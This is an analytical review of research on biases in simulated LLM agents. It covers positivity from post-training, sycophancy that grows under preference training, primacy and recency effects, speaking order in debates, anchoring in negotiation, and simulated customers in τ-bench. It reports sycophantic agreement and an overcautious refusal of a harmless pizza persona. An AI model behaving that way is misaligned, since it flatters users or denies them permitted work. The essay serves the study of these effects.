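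The base model also may not have been answering as a person would. The prompt labelled the text it had to continue as an assistant's reply, and the model's training text may have included conversations with chatbots, so it could have been imitating one. Marks and Vollberg also had no post-trained version of the same model to compare it with. The closest was the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, which was the exception among the post-trained models. If anything, that is weak evidence that post-training reduced the bias in this family, though the difference in size or prompts could also explain it.

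Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary. They suggest that the bias comes from human text, where positive words are more common even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones. A model that learned the value of outcomes from the way people write about them might therefore underrate losses. In the high-street example, it might give too little weight to the shop owner's lost customers. But other material in the prompt weakened the bias in this experiment, and an agent in a conversation has the whole transcript in its prompt. Ratings also differ from dialogue. A model can rate a loss as mild and still write a furious letter about it, and some models that write warmly lean towards "no" in yes-or-no verdicts.

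### The same model before and after

The most direct evidence comes from comparing text that base and post-trained versions of the same model wrote in response to the same prompts. Two early comparisons found that post-training made the text more positive. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) measured the sentiment of models' completions of sentences about racial and religious groups, such as "The Atheist man was very". After RLHF, the completions were much more positive for all the groups. The sentiment classifier had obvious limits, since it gave a score near zero to a respectful description of an atheist who derived his ethics from reason. The result also may not extend to everyday subjects, because training a model to be harmless should make it kinder about religious groups but not necessarily more cheerful in general.

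*Llama 2* (2023), the report on an earlier generation of Meta's models, includes VADER sentiment scores for completions of sentences from Wikipedia. The chat version scored higher than the base version for 15 of 18 groups of professions at one model size and for all 18 at another. Part of the rise may come from instructions rather than raters' preferences. Meta's developers generated some of the training responses with instructions to be "safe and positive", then trained the model to respond that way without the instructions.

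This kind of safety training can also override a persona, which would make a model little use for playing an angry shopkeeper, for example. In one of the report's examples of an unnecessary refusal, the prompt describes a woman who has strong opinions about pizza and thinks pineapple on it is an abomination, then invites her out for a slice. The model declines, saying that strong opinions about pizza aren't appropriate in a professional setting and that it's important to respect other people's tastes.

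More recent evidence is mixed. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models write one-sentence replies to social media posts and trained a classifier to distinguish them from real replies. Base models' replies were harder to detect than those of post-trained models, but they were not clearly closer to human replies in tone. Two of the base models, from the Llama and Apertus families, were among those that differed from people in the most categories of vocabulary, which included positive emotion and optimism.

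In a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training had the opposite effect on tone. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about 171 emotions and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each one. They compared these patterns in the base and post-trained versions just before each replied to a user. Post-training had strengthened the patterns for "gloomy", "brooding" and "reflective" and weakened those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version's reply sounded flattered, while the post-trained version replied that "praise like that actually makes me a bit uncomfortable".

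These are mostly measurements of internal activity, and they concern the assistant character, so a persona might behave differently. The patterns for "spiteful" and "obstinate" weakened too. If that carried over to personas, a simulated town meeting could become less cheerful and still have nobody willing to argue.

Post-trained models don't always make other people's text more positive. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked a version of Llama 3.1 to improve written arguments. The tone became clearly more negative in 335 cases and clearly more positive in 211, and overall it moved towards neutral. They didn't test the base version, so their results are only weak evidence about which training stage was responsible. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) links a similar shift towards neutral to preference training in particular, which weakened the sentiment of summaries by 25% to 40%, depending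 on the method.

### What the preferences are about

The effect of preference training on tone therefore depends on which responses developers reward, and the raters' taste may matter less than it seems. Developers now often use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish a version from each stage of training.

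In 125,000 of the pairs, the response labeled "better" came from a large model and the "worse" one from a small model, without anyone judging either. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. A model can evidently pick up a habit from preference data even when no rater favored it. A cheerful tone could spread the same way, although the study measured agreement, not tone.

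The positive tone may already exist in a weaker form before post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the components of Llama 3.1 8B that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer were already doing so in the base model. In the post-trained version, the ten strongest components had more than twice the effect. If tone works similarly, the two explanations are compatible, because the model would learn the tendency from human text and post-training would strengthen it.

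Differences in preference data might also explain why the two reasoning models were less positive in the chatrooms. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a bias towards harmless options through the training of two versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo. The bias jumped at the DPO stage in the chat version but stayed near the base model's level throughout in the reasoning version. Both versions went through DPO, but the chat version's preference pairs compared ways of responding to users, while the reasoning version's pairs compared strong and weak reasoning. If o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner had less training on how to please a user, that alone could have made them less positive, and asking an ordinary chat model to reason first wouldn't have the same effect.

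## Order within a single prompt, and runs of earlier verdicts

When a single model reads a single text, no other speakers can build on an early remark, so any advantage the remark has must come from its position in the prompt. Such experiments have found primacy effects, recency effects and sometimes neither, depending on the model and the task.

### Labels, facts and adjectives

In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave gpt-3.5-turbo a text and a numbered list of labels to choose from. For "I need a new PIN", the right label was "change pin". They then shuffled the labels and asked again. The answer changed 87.9% of the time in a task with 42 labels for how two things in a sentence are related, 69.3% of the time when the model sorted Reddit comments by emotion, and 35.7% of the time when it labelled requests from bank customers. The researchers had set the randomness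 of the output to its minimum, so the new order probably caused the changes. The model tended to choose labels near the top of the list, and having it reason step by step first made almost no difference.

But the numbering may have contributed to this. Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, points out that the labels changed position while the numbers always ran upwards from 1. Low numbers are more common in text than high ones, and a model that tended to answer with low numbers would appear to have a primacy effect.

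Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, tested recall in base models. The prompt listed up to 20 facts, such as "Paul has a guitar" and "Ann has a bike", followed by filler and an unfinished sentence about one of the people. The model was right if its most probable noun was the one listed for that person. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, did best on facts from the start and end of the list, much as people do in memory experiments. In Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size, the advantage for early facts appeared at every size, but the advantage for late facts appeared in only some of the models and not in the smallest.

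GPT-J also lost the late advantage when Janik followed the list with ten more facts about the same people, such as their occupations. Conversations often return to the same people and things, so the recency effect may be weaker in a transcript than in a plain list.

Agents in a conversation have to form opinions as well as recall facts. Hämäläinen's version of Asch's experiment on impressions is closer to a test of forming opinions. It used 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three good and three bad traits, but one description listed the good traits first and the other listed the bad traits first. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first chose which of the two to interview. In a second condition, they rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5.

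| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing between the two** | | | |
| Chose good traits first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Chose bad traits first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| No preference | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Refused | 1.5% | 0% | 100% |
| **Rating each alone** | | | |
| Good traits first scored higher | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Bad traits first scored higher | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
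| Equal scores | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

When the models had to choose between the two candidates, GPT-4o favoured the one whose good traits came first, and Claude refused because the candidates were identical. When they rated the candidates separately, all three models favoured the one whose bad traits came first. Where the scores differed, that candidate scored higher 71% of the time with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude and 98% with Gemini. Asch's listeners also judged one list at a time, so the separate ratings are the closer comparison with people, and in them the models showed the opposite tendency. Hämäläinen suggests a recency effect, since the good traits came last, nearest to the point where the model wrote its answer.

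Gemini's even split in the first condition could mean that order had no effect, but it could also hide a preference for one label. Hämäläinen randomly labelled the candidates A and B, so a model that always answered "A" would also have chosen each kind of candidate about half the time. The paper doesn't break the choices down by letter.

### Newer models

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, used a design that avoids this kind of problem. Gemma 4 e4b, a small Google model, read two short documents that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall" (two ways of running a project), and had to pick one. Fitch ran each pair of words in four versions, so that each word came first and appeared in each document equally often. Averaging over the four versions cancels out any preference for a particular word.

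Across 13 word pairs, the first document had an advantage in all ten prompt styles, but its size varied about fivefold. If nothing else favoured either answer, the first document's answer would win about 54% of the time in the style with the weakest effect and 71% in the one with the strongest. The advantage was generally larger when the two documents were identical except for the answer. Wording that presented one document as an official guideline and the other as a recent update had about four times as much influence as order.

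*Lost at the End* (2026) found a strong primacy effect in Qwen models that answer questions about images using retrieved passages. The models did 16 to 26 percentage points better when the useful passage came first than when it came last. Putting it in the middle was about as bad as putting it last.

Order seems to matter most when the content doesn't clearly favor one answer. Reordering changed ChatGPT's answers most often on the tasks that were hardest for it, and the effect in Gemma was strongest when the documents differed in only one word. Speakers in a debate rarely make the same point in the same words, so these tests may overstate the effect of position in a transcript. But position could matter more when two agents make equally vague and agreeable remarks.

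### Why position matters

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* lets a token take in information from other tokens. Attention in these models is usually *causal*, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The earlier a token appears, the more tokens can draw on it.

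Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out how this advantage grows from layer to layer. Take a text of four tokens and suppose that each one divides its attention equally among the tokens it can draw on. After one layer, each of the four contributes a quarter of what the last token contains. In the second layer, the last token again draws equally on all four, but by now the second, third and fourth all contain some of the first. The first token's share rises to

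1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 0.52,

while the last token's own share falls to 1/4 × 1/4 ≈ 0.06. As more layers follow, the share of the first token approaches 1, whatever the text is about. Wu and colleagues proved that this happens even if attention isn't equal, under fairly mild conditions.

Real models don't go that far, partly because of *residual connections*, which carry each token's previous state forward and add the result of attention to it. Suppose that half of a token's new state comes from its old one and half from attention. In the four-token example, the shares then look like this:

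| Share in the last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Two layers, with residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

In the bottom row the two ends have more influence than the middle. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the same pattern for long texts. With *H* layers of equal attention and no residual connections, the influence of a token that stands a fraction *x* of the way through the text is proportional to

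(ln(1 / *x*))^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!.

With one layer, a token's influence on the output is the same at every position. With more layers, influence rises more steeply towards the start. Residual connections add a peak at the end, which makes the curve U-shaped. Chowdhury found this U shape in Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks with random weights, so training can't have caused it there. A trained Qwen2 model still had the U, along with smaller peaks at the boundaries between documents. If changes of speaker have a similar effect, individual turns in a transcript might have their own peaks.

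*Position encodings* give a model information about where tokens stand in the text. The common types favour nearby tokens and so strengthen recency. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined causal attention, residual connections and position encodings in one theory and compared its predictions with trained models. They measured a token's influence by how much a small change to it would alter the probability of the model's next word. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for a version of the theory without residual connections.

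Training data can add its own position effects. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the networks favoured early items, and networks with more layers favoured them more strongly. When the match in training was always first or last, the networks with position encodings did well at both ends of the list and worse in the middle.

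Janik argues that models learn the U shape from human writing, because people arrange their texts in ways that suit human memory. The main evidence is that the smallest Pythia model has the same kind of position encoding as the others but no advantage for late items. This is reasonable evidence about recency but weak evidence about primacy, which appeared at every size, as the theory of causal attention would predict. Morita's own experiment also counts against human writing as the only source, because a network trained only on lists of random numbers remembered the earliest ones best. That network had no attention mechanism, so primacy effects evidently have more than one possible cause.

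All this theory concerns influence, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave its link to task performance to future work. A token can strongly influence an answer without making the answer agree with it. An agent's prompt also usually begins with the instructions and the persona, with the transcript further down, so primacy from causal attention should mostly increase the persona's influence. In the high-street conversation, it would give more weight to the shop owner's thin profits than to the teacher's opening remark about musicians. If musicians still become the main topic, the agents' replies to one another are a more likely cause than the architecture.

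### Verdicts after earlier verdicts

An agent's prompt also contains its own earlier turns. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) studied how a model judge's earlier answers shift its next one, which he calls the accumulated message effect. Companies use models to review code and moderate comments, for example, and judging many items in one conversation is cheaper than starting a new one for each.

Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question had 21 test items, of which seven were clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad. The models judged each item on its own and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts on other items. These verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit had prepared them in advance, and all were correct. With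 ten repetitions of each condition, the experiment took 84,088 model calls.

The *bias score* for an item is

BS = P(target | history) − P(target | no history),

where P is the share of the repetitions in which the model gave the target answer. The target is "no" after a mostly negative or balanced history and "yes" after a mostly positive one. After a skewed history, a positive score therefore means that the model moved towards the majority of the earlier verdicts.

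The average score was −0.054. Temkit sums this up as a change of about five percentage points in P(no), the probability of a "no", and describes the models as drifting towards "no". By the paper's own formula, however, they drifted towards "yes":

| Earlier verdicts | Target answer | Average bias score | Change in P(no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "no" | −0.113 | down 11.3 points |
| Half and half | "no" | −0.101 | down 10.1 points |
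| 90% "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | down 5.3 points |

Other results in the paper support this reading. On the code questions, GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of answering "yes" was 0.13 without a history and rose after both kinds of skewed history. The same model rejected five borderline comments every time it judged them alone, but accepted them every time after ten mostly negative verdicts. The average of −0.054 also mixes scores with different targets. On a single scale, P(no) fell by about nine points on average.

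Temkit also reports that negative history shifted verdicts 1.52 times as much as positive history. This ratio compares the average size of the shifts, 0.169 and 0.111, regardless of direction. On average, a mostly negative history raised the share of "yes" by about one percentage point compared with a balanced history, and a mostly positive one lowered it by about five. This looks like a contrast effect, in which an item seems better after a run of bad ones. The effect is much smaller than that of having any verdicts in the history at all.

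One possible explanation is that the models were too strict at first and used the earlier verdicts to calibrate their threshold for "yes". A third of the pieces of code were meant to be clearly good, so a 0.13 probability of "yes" seems too low. When Temkit replaced the verdicts with 50 trivia questions and answers, P(no) on the code fell by only 5 points in GPT-4.1 Nano and 18 in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 30 and 45 points after 50 balanced verdicts. Most of the shift therefore seems to come from seeing other items judged, although trivia also had some effect in Llama.

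Llama 3.2 3B's initial strictness is also evidence that positivity bias isn't universal. It gave "yes" a probability of only 0.14 on the code, while other Llama models wrote more cheerfully than people do in the simulated chatrooms.

### How large and how lasting the effect is

Temkit gives the overall effect as *d* = −0.17, where *d* is the average bias score divided by its standard deviation. This is small by the usual conventions. About 7% of the responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", and *d* could be anywhere from −0.32 to −0.03 depending on what those answers would have been. The average also mixes two targets, which makes *d* a poor guide to the size of the shift. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common answer differed from the one the model gave without a history. The effect was about twice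 as large for the items a model had judged least consistently on their own (*d* = −0.36) as for those it had always judged the same way (*d* = −0.15).

Five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as fifty, and the length of the history had almost no correlation with the bias score. Temkit didn't test fewer than five, so a single verdict might be enough to produce the effect. The effect may not level off this early in every model. In a separate test on code, increasing the number of earlier verdicts from 5 to 50 raised Llama's probability of "yes" by another 0.04 when the verdicts were mostly negative, and by 0.13 when they were mostly positive.

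Temkit also tested whether the position of the skewed verdicts mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged code after 50 verdicts, of which 45 were balanced and five were skewed towards "no". The average score was −0.36 with the skewed verdicts at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread out. These differences could easily have arisen by chance, and Temkit concludes that neither primacy nor recency explains the effect.

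However, the balanced verdicts could have produced nearly all of it. After 50 balanced verdicts and no skewed ones, the same two models averaged about −0.38 on the same pieces of code. If the five skewed verdicts added almost nothing, their position couldn't matter much. The experiment found no primacy effect, but it probably wouldn't have found one even if the models weigh early verdicts more heavily.

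### From verdicts to dialogue

Temkit's results are limited evidence about simulated conversations, because a yes-or-no verdict differs from a turn in a conversation. The earlier verdicts were about other items, so they contained no direct evidence about the next one, and letting them change the answer was usually a mistake. Speakers in a conversation discuss the same subject, so a shop owner who changes his mind after hearing the nurse may have heard a good argument. Only a human baseline would show whether he gives her words too much weight.

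Temkit's main experiment also measured one answer at a time and discarded each one afterward. In a conversation, even a shift of five points might build up over thirty turns, or the personas might cancel it out.

In a smaller experiment, Temkit let three models build their own history by judging all 21 items in one conversation. P(no) rose from 0.07 near the start to 1 by the fourteenth item. But the good items came first and the bad ones last, so the rise could have happened without any influence from earlier answers. When Temkit mixed good and bad items, P(no) showed no clear trend over the conversation.

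"Yes" and "no" are poor measures of tone. If the question is whether code should be rejected, "yes" is the unfavourable answer. Temkit asked the question this way to find out whether the models were reacting to the word "no" or to the idea of rejection, but with only 21 items per model the results were inconclusive. In a dialogue, the shop owner could refuse to support the street closure and still praise the musicians, and a count of verdicts would miss the praise.

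## Who speaks first in a simulated debate

When agents take turns, an early remark can gain influence in a way it can't within a single prompt, by changing what later speakers write. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested this in debates about multiple-choice questions. A capable agent prevailed far more often when it spoke before two weaker agents than when it spoke after them.

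Each debate had two agents running on the same weak model and one running on a stronger model. Xu and colleagues used seven models to form ten such pairings, such as GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, and gave them 798 questions from four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In each of four rounds, every agent read the debate so far and gave an answer with a brief justification. The majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. Every team debated each question twice, once with the strong agent speaking first in each round and once with it speaking last.

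To measure influence, the researchers also had each model answer the questions alone. They scored a question only if the two models' solo answers differed and the group ended up with one of those two answers. About 45% of the questions met both conditions. On those questions,

strong agent's influence = (questions on which the group chose the strong model's solo answer) / (all scored questions),

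and the weak agents' influence is the remainder.

The strong agent's influence was 79.84% when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Speaking first increased its influence in all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark, by 0.1 to 58.5 percentage points. The weak agents' share of the disagreements rose from about 20% to 41% when they spoke first, so they still usually lost. Averaged over the two orders, the side that spoke first won 60.5% of the time.

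| Benchmark | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 81% | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82% | 63% | 75% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75% | 54% | 61% | 59% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81% | 45% | 54% | 49% |

Speaking order mattered more on harder benchmarks. This fits the results for single prompts, where order had the most effect when the content didn't clearly favour one answer. Speaking order also had a larger effect on influence when the two models were closer in ability.

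Overall accuracy changed much less than influence. It was 66.43% when the strong agent spoke last and 68.78% when it spoke first. The 21-point rise applied to 45% of the questions, so a different side won on about nine in every hundred, but the group got only about two more right. On some of those questions the weak agents had been right, and on others both sides were wrong. A simulated town meeting has no answer key, so a researcher who looked only at the quality of the decisions could easily miss a large change in which agents made them.

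### Late and outnumbered

Speaking position may not explain the whole difference, because it also determined how many opponents' answers the strong agent had read. When the strong agent spoke last, it had read answers from two agents that shared a model. The second of those agents had read the first one's answer, so the two probably agreed most of the time. When the strong agent spoke first, the next speaker had read only one opposing answer. The strong agent may therefore have yielded to a majority when it spoke last, and might have done so in a different speaking order too.

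Xu and colleagues accurately describe their result as the total effect of changing the order, but their name for it, "first-speaker bias", suggests a narrower effect. A debate between one strong and one weak agent would remove the weak agents' majority. Placing the strong agent between the two weak ones would show how much the second opponent adds.

The first speaker is also the only agent that answers without having read anyone else. In one of the printed debates, the question was how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to its shaft. Alone, the strong model correctly answered that they go by the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, both weak agents spoke before it and said that engineers go by the thickness of the key, and the strong agent immediately agreed. Its correct answer never appeared in the transcript, so the others could not consider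 it.

Xu and colleagues cite research in which early advocates also had outsized influence on human group decisions. But they didn't test human groups themselves, so their results can't show whether agents defer to early speakers more than people do.

### Agreeable agents give way

Next, Xu and colleagues tried to help the strong agent when it spoke last by prompting some of the agents to have high or low agreeableness. They told agents with high agreeableness to accommodate the others' reasoning and to favour compromise if disagreement remained. They told agents with low agreeableness to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to keep their own answers unless they met strong counter-evidence. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with debates without these prompts.

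| Who received the prompt | Agreeableness | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | Low | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent | High | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Both weak agents | Low | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Both weak agents | High | +3.8 | 0.0 |

The less agreeable side gained influence in all four cases. Speaking last reduced the strong agent's influence, but making it stubborn restored almost half of that loss. An agreeable strong agent won only 47.8% of the disagreements, even though it ran on the better model. These results suggest a link between positivity bias and primacy effects. If preference training makes agents accommodating, it probably also gives more influence to whoever spoke before them.

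Giving the strong agent more influence didn't always help the group, apparently because the weak agents had something useful to add. When Xu and colleagues combined a stubborn strong agent with agreeable weak ones, the strong agent's influence rose to 71.4%, but accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 68.1% when only the strong agent had a prompt.

The evidence about agreeableness is weaker than it looks in the table. Xu and colleagues also tested extraversion prompts, which reduced the influence of the side that received them by three to four points, whether the prompts specified high or low extraversion. Perhaps any personality prompt makes an agent a little less influential. If so, the 3.8-point gain from making the weak agents agreeable may have nothing to do with agreeableness.

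The main prompts also came close to telling the agents whether to change their answers. In a further test with one pairing, Xu and colleagues asked only for high or low agreeableness, without describing how the agent should behave. The strong agent's influence was then about 4 points higher with low agreeableness than with high. With the full instructions, the difference for the same pairing was 18 to 23 points on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the explicit instructions. An agent merely described as easy-going may give way much less often.

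The strong agent spoke last in all these tests. Being stubborn might help an agent just as much when it speaks first. If so, agreeableness would change who wins without changing how much the order matters.

### Debates between two agents

In a debate between two agents, neither can be outnumbered. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, ran more than 8,600 such debates on topics such as banning junk food from schools and lowering the voting age. One agent argued for the proposal and the other against it, and each tried to convince the other. The agent that spoke first won 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the model (Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS or Mistral) and the side the agent argued.

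The researchers suggest two explanations, sycophancy and *anchoring*, which is the pull of an initial piece of information on later judgements. They didn't test either. The rules of the debate may also have contributed, because the second speaker gets the first chance to give in. Suppose that each agent gives in with probability *q* on each of its turns after the opening statement. The opener then wins with probability

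1 / (2 − *q*).

Debates in which both agents were polite lasted about eight turns, which would make *q* about 1/7 and give the opener a 54% chance of winning, four percentage points above even, without any bias. The real debates varied much less in length than this model predicts, so the advantage from the rules could have been considerably larger or smaller.

In most of the debates, the researchers also made one agent rude. The rude agent won 60% to 64% of the time with Llama and GPT-OSS and about 75% with Mistral, which fits the finding that influence shifts towards the less agreeable side. Being rude was a bigger advantage than speaking first for Mistral, but a smaller one for Llama.

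### First offers

Bargaining gives a more precise measure of influence, because both the first offer and the outcome are prices. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had agents haggle over 161 items from online classified ads. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price. For one apartment, the seller wanted $2,550 a month and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. A seller that opened at $2,550 settled for $2,150, while one that opened at $2,750 got $2,450.

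To compare deals on different items, the researchers scored each deal from the seller's side, with 1 for the target price and 0 for the lowest price they counted as acceptable. Telling the seller to open high raised the average score with all four models tested, for example from 0.61 to 0.98 with GPT-4o and from 0.15 to 0.78 with Llama 3. Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced the seller's gain but didn't remove it, except with QwQ, a reasoning model, which did as well when warned as it had against an ordinary seller.

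In 32 of the 50 negotiations that the researchers read closely, a GPT-4o buyer reported more satisfaction after facing the high opening offer, even though the average price was higher. The researchers suggest that the buyer saw the seller's larger concession as a success. Human negotiators can also be satisfied with poor deals. Anyone who judged these negotiations by the buyers' ratings would have missed that the buyers paid more on average.

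Takenami and colleagues also gave the agents random personalities and found no correlation between a buyer's agreeableness and how much the high opening offer cost it. This is compatible with the debate results, because Xu and colleagues measured whether agreeable agents lose more often, while Takenami and colleagues measured whether the first offer affects them more. A buyer who always pays $100 too much does badly in every negotiation, but the opening offer has no effect on it. Takenami and colleagues also described the personalities with lists of adjectives and didn't instruct the agents about when to give way.

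A seller told to open high keeps that instruction in its prompt and may bargain harder throughout, so the first offer may not account for the whole effect. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* by setting the opening price themselves. When they lowered the opening price of a camera from $550 to $520, the average deal price fell by $5 to $15 with three older Gemini models as buyers. When they let the buyer make the first offer, the deal price fell further with two of the models and rose with the third.

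In the largest and most recent of these experiments, it hardly mattered who went first. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, bargain over the quantity and price of a wholesale order. Averaged over the models, buyers got 54.1% of the joint profit when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did. The stated cost of delay to each side explained far more of the variation. A general first-mover advantage as large as the one in the debates would have shown up in these averages, although an average can hide opposite effects in different models.

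These results are compatible because the effect of making a more ambitious first offer is different from the effect of going first. A high opening price may well raise the final price, but the buyer can reply with a very low offer, and if the two offers have about equally strong effects, who goes first makes little difference. The agents in this experiment also knew the costs, the retail price and the profit formulas, so they could judge an offer without relying on the first number they saw.

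Liang and Xu also report that when buyers opened, the first offer and the final contract had a correlation of 0.91 for quantity and 0.86 for payment. Differences in the buyers' expected sales could explain this without anchoring. Half of the buyers expected to sell about 80 units and opened by asking for 78 on average, while the other half expected to sell about 40 and asked for 42. A buyer who expected to sell more would ask for more and end up with more even if the first offer had no influence on the seller.

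### When the advantage fades

An early advantage doesn't always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) simulated debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements. Another model scored every statement from 1 to 7 for how strongly the speaker agreed with a position on the topic.

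The experiment covered all six speaking orders for the three agents, and the order affected the average attitude in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes were about the same whether the first speaker was neutral or partisan.

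Simple imitation would produce this pattern. If each agent keeps 0.8 of the previous turn's attitude, as in the invented example about tone, a difference in the opening turn shrinks to 11% of its original size after ten turns (0.8¹⁰) and to 0.1% after thirty. The difference would last only if agents kept going back to the opening statement. Each agent's persona also keeps returning it towards its own party's views.

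The closing statements may also have hidden an effect of speaking order. When Bandaru and colleagues announced that the debate was ending, the Republican agents moved sharply towards the Democrats' position on most topics. They moved much less without the announcement. If the models fall back on a default opinion when they sum up, the final scores would be similar even if speaking order had affected them one round earlier.

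The debates about multiple-choice questions gave an early lead fewer chances to fade. The agents had no persona to return to, and once all three agreed on an answer, no agent was left to argue for another. In a pilot test, Xu and colleagues found that agreement rose steeply in the first few rounds and mostly levelled off by the fourth. In the two-agent debates, the first concession ended the conversation. How much the first speaker gains therefore probably depends on how the conversation ends. A simulation that stops as soon as the agents agree, or after two rounds, will tend to preserve an advantage that would fade in a longer one.

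### Speaking last and being read last

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like the opposite effect. Ten agents first answered a question independently, then each read all the answers and gave a new one. The researchers changed only the order of the answers in the text the agents read, and the answers near the end had more influence.

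Placing the correct answers last raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on logic puzzles from 41.2% in an ordinary debate to 64.0%. GPT-4o-mini, which was already right 87.2% of the time, gained only 3.2 points. Wrong answers also benefited from being placed last. In another test, the agents read 40 answers in favour of one conclusion, followed by a growing number in favour of another. Zhang and colleagues report that about 20 later answers were enough to shift the outcome by 50%.

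This is a recency effect in reading, and it can give the first speaker an advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every agent has a 70% chance of adopting the last opinion it has read. In the high-street conversation, the teacher opens in favour of the closure. The shop owner is privately against it, but he has just read the teacher's turn, so he supports the plan 70% of the time, which gives the first speaker the advantage. Now suppose that the two write down their opinions separately, and that the nurse, who has no opinion yet, reads the teacher's first and the shop owner's second. She opposes the closure 70% of the time, in line with the last opinion she read. The agents have the same bias in both cases, but in the second case the shop owner commits himself before he reads what the teacher wrote.

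Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction between their experiment and the one by Zhang and colleagues. Reordering existing answers changes only how agents read them, while reordering the speakers also changes the answers themselves. A test that shuffles existing answers may therefore even point to the wrong speaker.

Both effects can occur in the same debate. In the one about the metal key, the strong agent spoke last, so its answer was the most recent in the transcript when the second round began. Speaking last didn't help in the ordinary version, because the agent had already adopted the weak agents' answer. When Xu and colleagues reran the debate with the prompt for low agreeableness, the strong agent stuck to its answer, the diameter of the shaft, and both weak agents switched to it on their next turn.

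## Simulated customers who are too easy to serve

A simulated customer that gives way easily makes the *service agent* it deals with look good. A service agent is an AI system that changes flights or refunds orders on a company's behalf. Developers test these systems before release and after each change. Recruiting people for every round is expensive, and using different people each time makes the rounds hard to compare, so developers often test with user simulators instead. If the simulated customers are more patient and forthcoming than real ones, a service agent can do well in testing and then struggle with the public.

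### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, the service agent has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up or changing entries in the company's database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the service agent can't see.

One of the customers is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more, but she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Under the policy, the only correct outcome is for the service agent to return the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and tell her both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

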